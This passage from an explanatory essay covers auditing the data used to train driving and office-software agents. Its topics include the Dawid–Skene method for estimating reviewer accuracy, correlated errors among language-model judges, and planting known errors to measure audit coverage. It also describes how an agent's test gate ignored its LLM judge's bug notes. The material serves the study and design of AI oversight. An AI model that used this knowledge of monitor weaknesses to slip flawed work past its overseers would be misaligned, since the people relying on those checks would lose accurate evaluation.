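The correction also assumes that reviewers are as accurate in the audit as they were in the test. Song and Wolfe's results give a reason to doubt this. If a company tests its reviewers on clips of which half are bad, they will probably catch a larger share of the bad clips in the test than in an audit where only 1% are bad, and the corrected rate will be too low.

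The test also needs correct answers. If the answers come from other people, the test measures how often reviewers agree with those people rather than the reviewers' accuracy, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. A company can correct for this too if it knows those people's error rates, but only if their mistakes are independent of the reviewers' mistakes.

### Accuracy without known answers

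Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate reviewers' accuracy from their verdicts alone. Several reviewers judge the same clips, and the method goes back and forth between two guesses:

1. Assume at first that the majority is right about each clip.
2. Estimate each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity against those answers.
3. Recalculate the probability that each clip is bad, giving more weight to the reviewers who seem more accurate.
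4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose 10% of the clips in a batch are bad. The method has concluded that Ana catches 90% of bad clips and accepts 99% of good ones, and that Ben and Carla each catch 60% and accept 95%. Ana rejects a clip that Ben and Carla accept. The odds that it is bad are

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.01) × (0.4 / 0.95)² ≈ 1.77

That is a probability of 64%, so the method overrules the majority.

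Estimating the error rate from reviewers' accept-or-reject verdicts alone requires at least three reviewers. Three reviewers' verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the error rate of the data and two accuracy figures per reviewer. Two reviewers would provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

*Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* used this kind of analysis on 30 medical reviewers who judged whether patients had suffered harm from their care. The reviewers' estimated sensitivity ranged from 5.6% to 93.1% and averaged 65%. A company with such estimates for its own reviewers could retrain some of them or stop relying on their verdicts.

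The count of unknowns works only if reviewers' mistakes are independent given the truth about a clip. If all the reviewers accept the same bad habit, such as the rolling stop, their agreement makes them look more accurate. Without independence, their verdicts give only a range of possible answers, according to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026).

Language models share many errors, so a panel of nine in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Asking one model repeatedly is no better. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had three models check hardware designs for bugs five times each and took each model's majority answer. All five answers were the same for 93–94% of the designs, and voting did not improve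 accuracy.

The method also sorts every clip into a fixed category such as good or bad, even though some qualities, such as following distance, vary continuously. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when quality is continuous, part of the error from this sorting remains no matter how many items reviewers judge.

### Planted errors

A company can test the whole audit by secretly adding known bad clips before the filters run, then counting how many the audit removes. Suppose it plants 200 clips, the filters select 120 of them, and reviewers reject 90 of those. The audit has caught 45% of the planted clips. If the same audit found 900 real errors, the estimated total is 900 / 0.45 = 2,000. This is capture–recapture again, with the planted clips as the marked fish. The company has to keep a list of the planted clips and remove the ones the audit missed, or it will train its agent on them.

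Planted errors test both the parts of an audit and the connections between them. The ordering agent's gate failed mostly because one of these connections was missing. In a set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge behind the gate recorded a suspected bug in 125, but the gate's verdicts depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, not on the judge's notes. Zhang and colleagues discovered this by comparing the raw notes with the verdicts, but a handful of planted defects would have shown that something was wrong.

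It is difficult to make planted errors as hard to find as real ones. If the audit catches 45% of the planted errors but only 9% of the real ones, the 900 real errors it found come from a total of 10,000, but the planted errors would give an estimate of 2,000. Mahmud compared real and artificial bugs on 42 hardware designs. Twelve models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which other language models had made while writing code, and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that an artificial bug changes one visible symbol, while a real bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found a similar gap for tools that search software automatically, partly because the program that inserts a bug has to put it somewhere the program can reach.

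Artificial errors can also be recognizable as artificial. Airports project images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage to test their security staff. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from an airport where staff detected 88% of them. The screeners judged that 34% looked wrong, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe or lay where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags.

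Edited demonstrations have the same problem. If a company delays the recorded braking by a second, the brake data no longer match the video. If it changes a recorded click from "Archive" to "Delete", the next screenshot still shows the message in the archive. A detector may flag the mismatch without being able to identify bad braking or a wrong click. Having people act out the mistakes on a test track or in a copy of the office software avoids the mismatch but costs more.

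Auditors can also make planted errors harder to spot. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert bugs and asked them to check that a language model missed each one in at least one of three attempts. People found these bugs harder to spot than natural ones. But a person had already caught the natural bugs in that comparison, so bugs nobody had noticed may have been even harder to spot.

Planting errors also changes how reviewers work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search screens of letters for a rare T. Adding screens in which the researchers had planted a T helped the students notice the real ones. When the students searched for both T and O, the benefit went mainly to whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. If a company plants mostly red-light violations, its reviewers will probably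 get better at catching those, and its measured detection rate will be a poor guide to how often they catch drivers who pull out in front of cyclists. The company should therefore plant several kinds of errors and calculate a separate detection rate for each.
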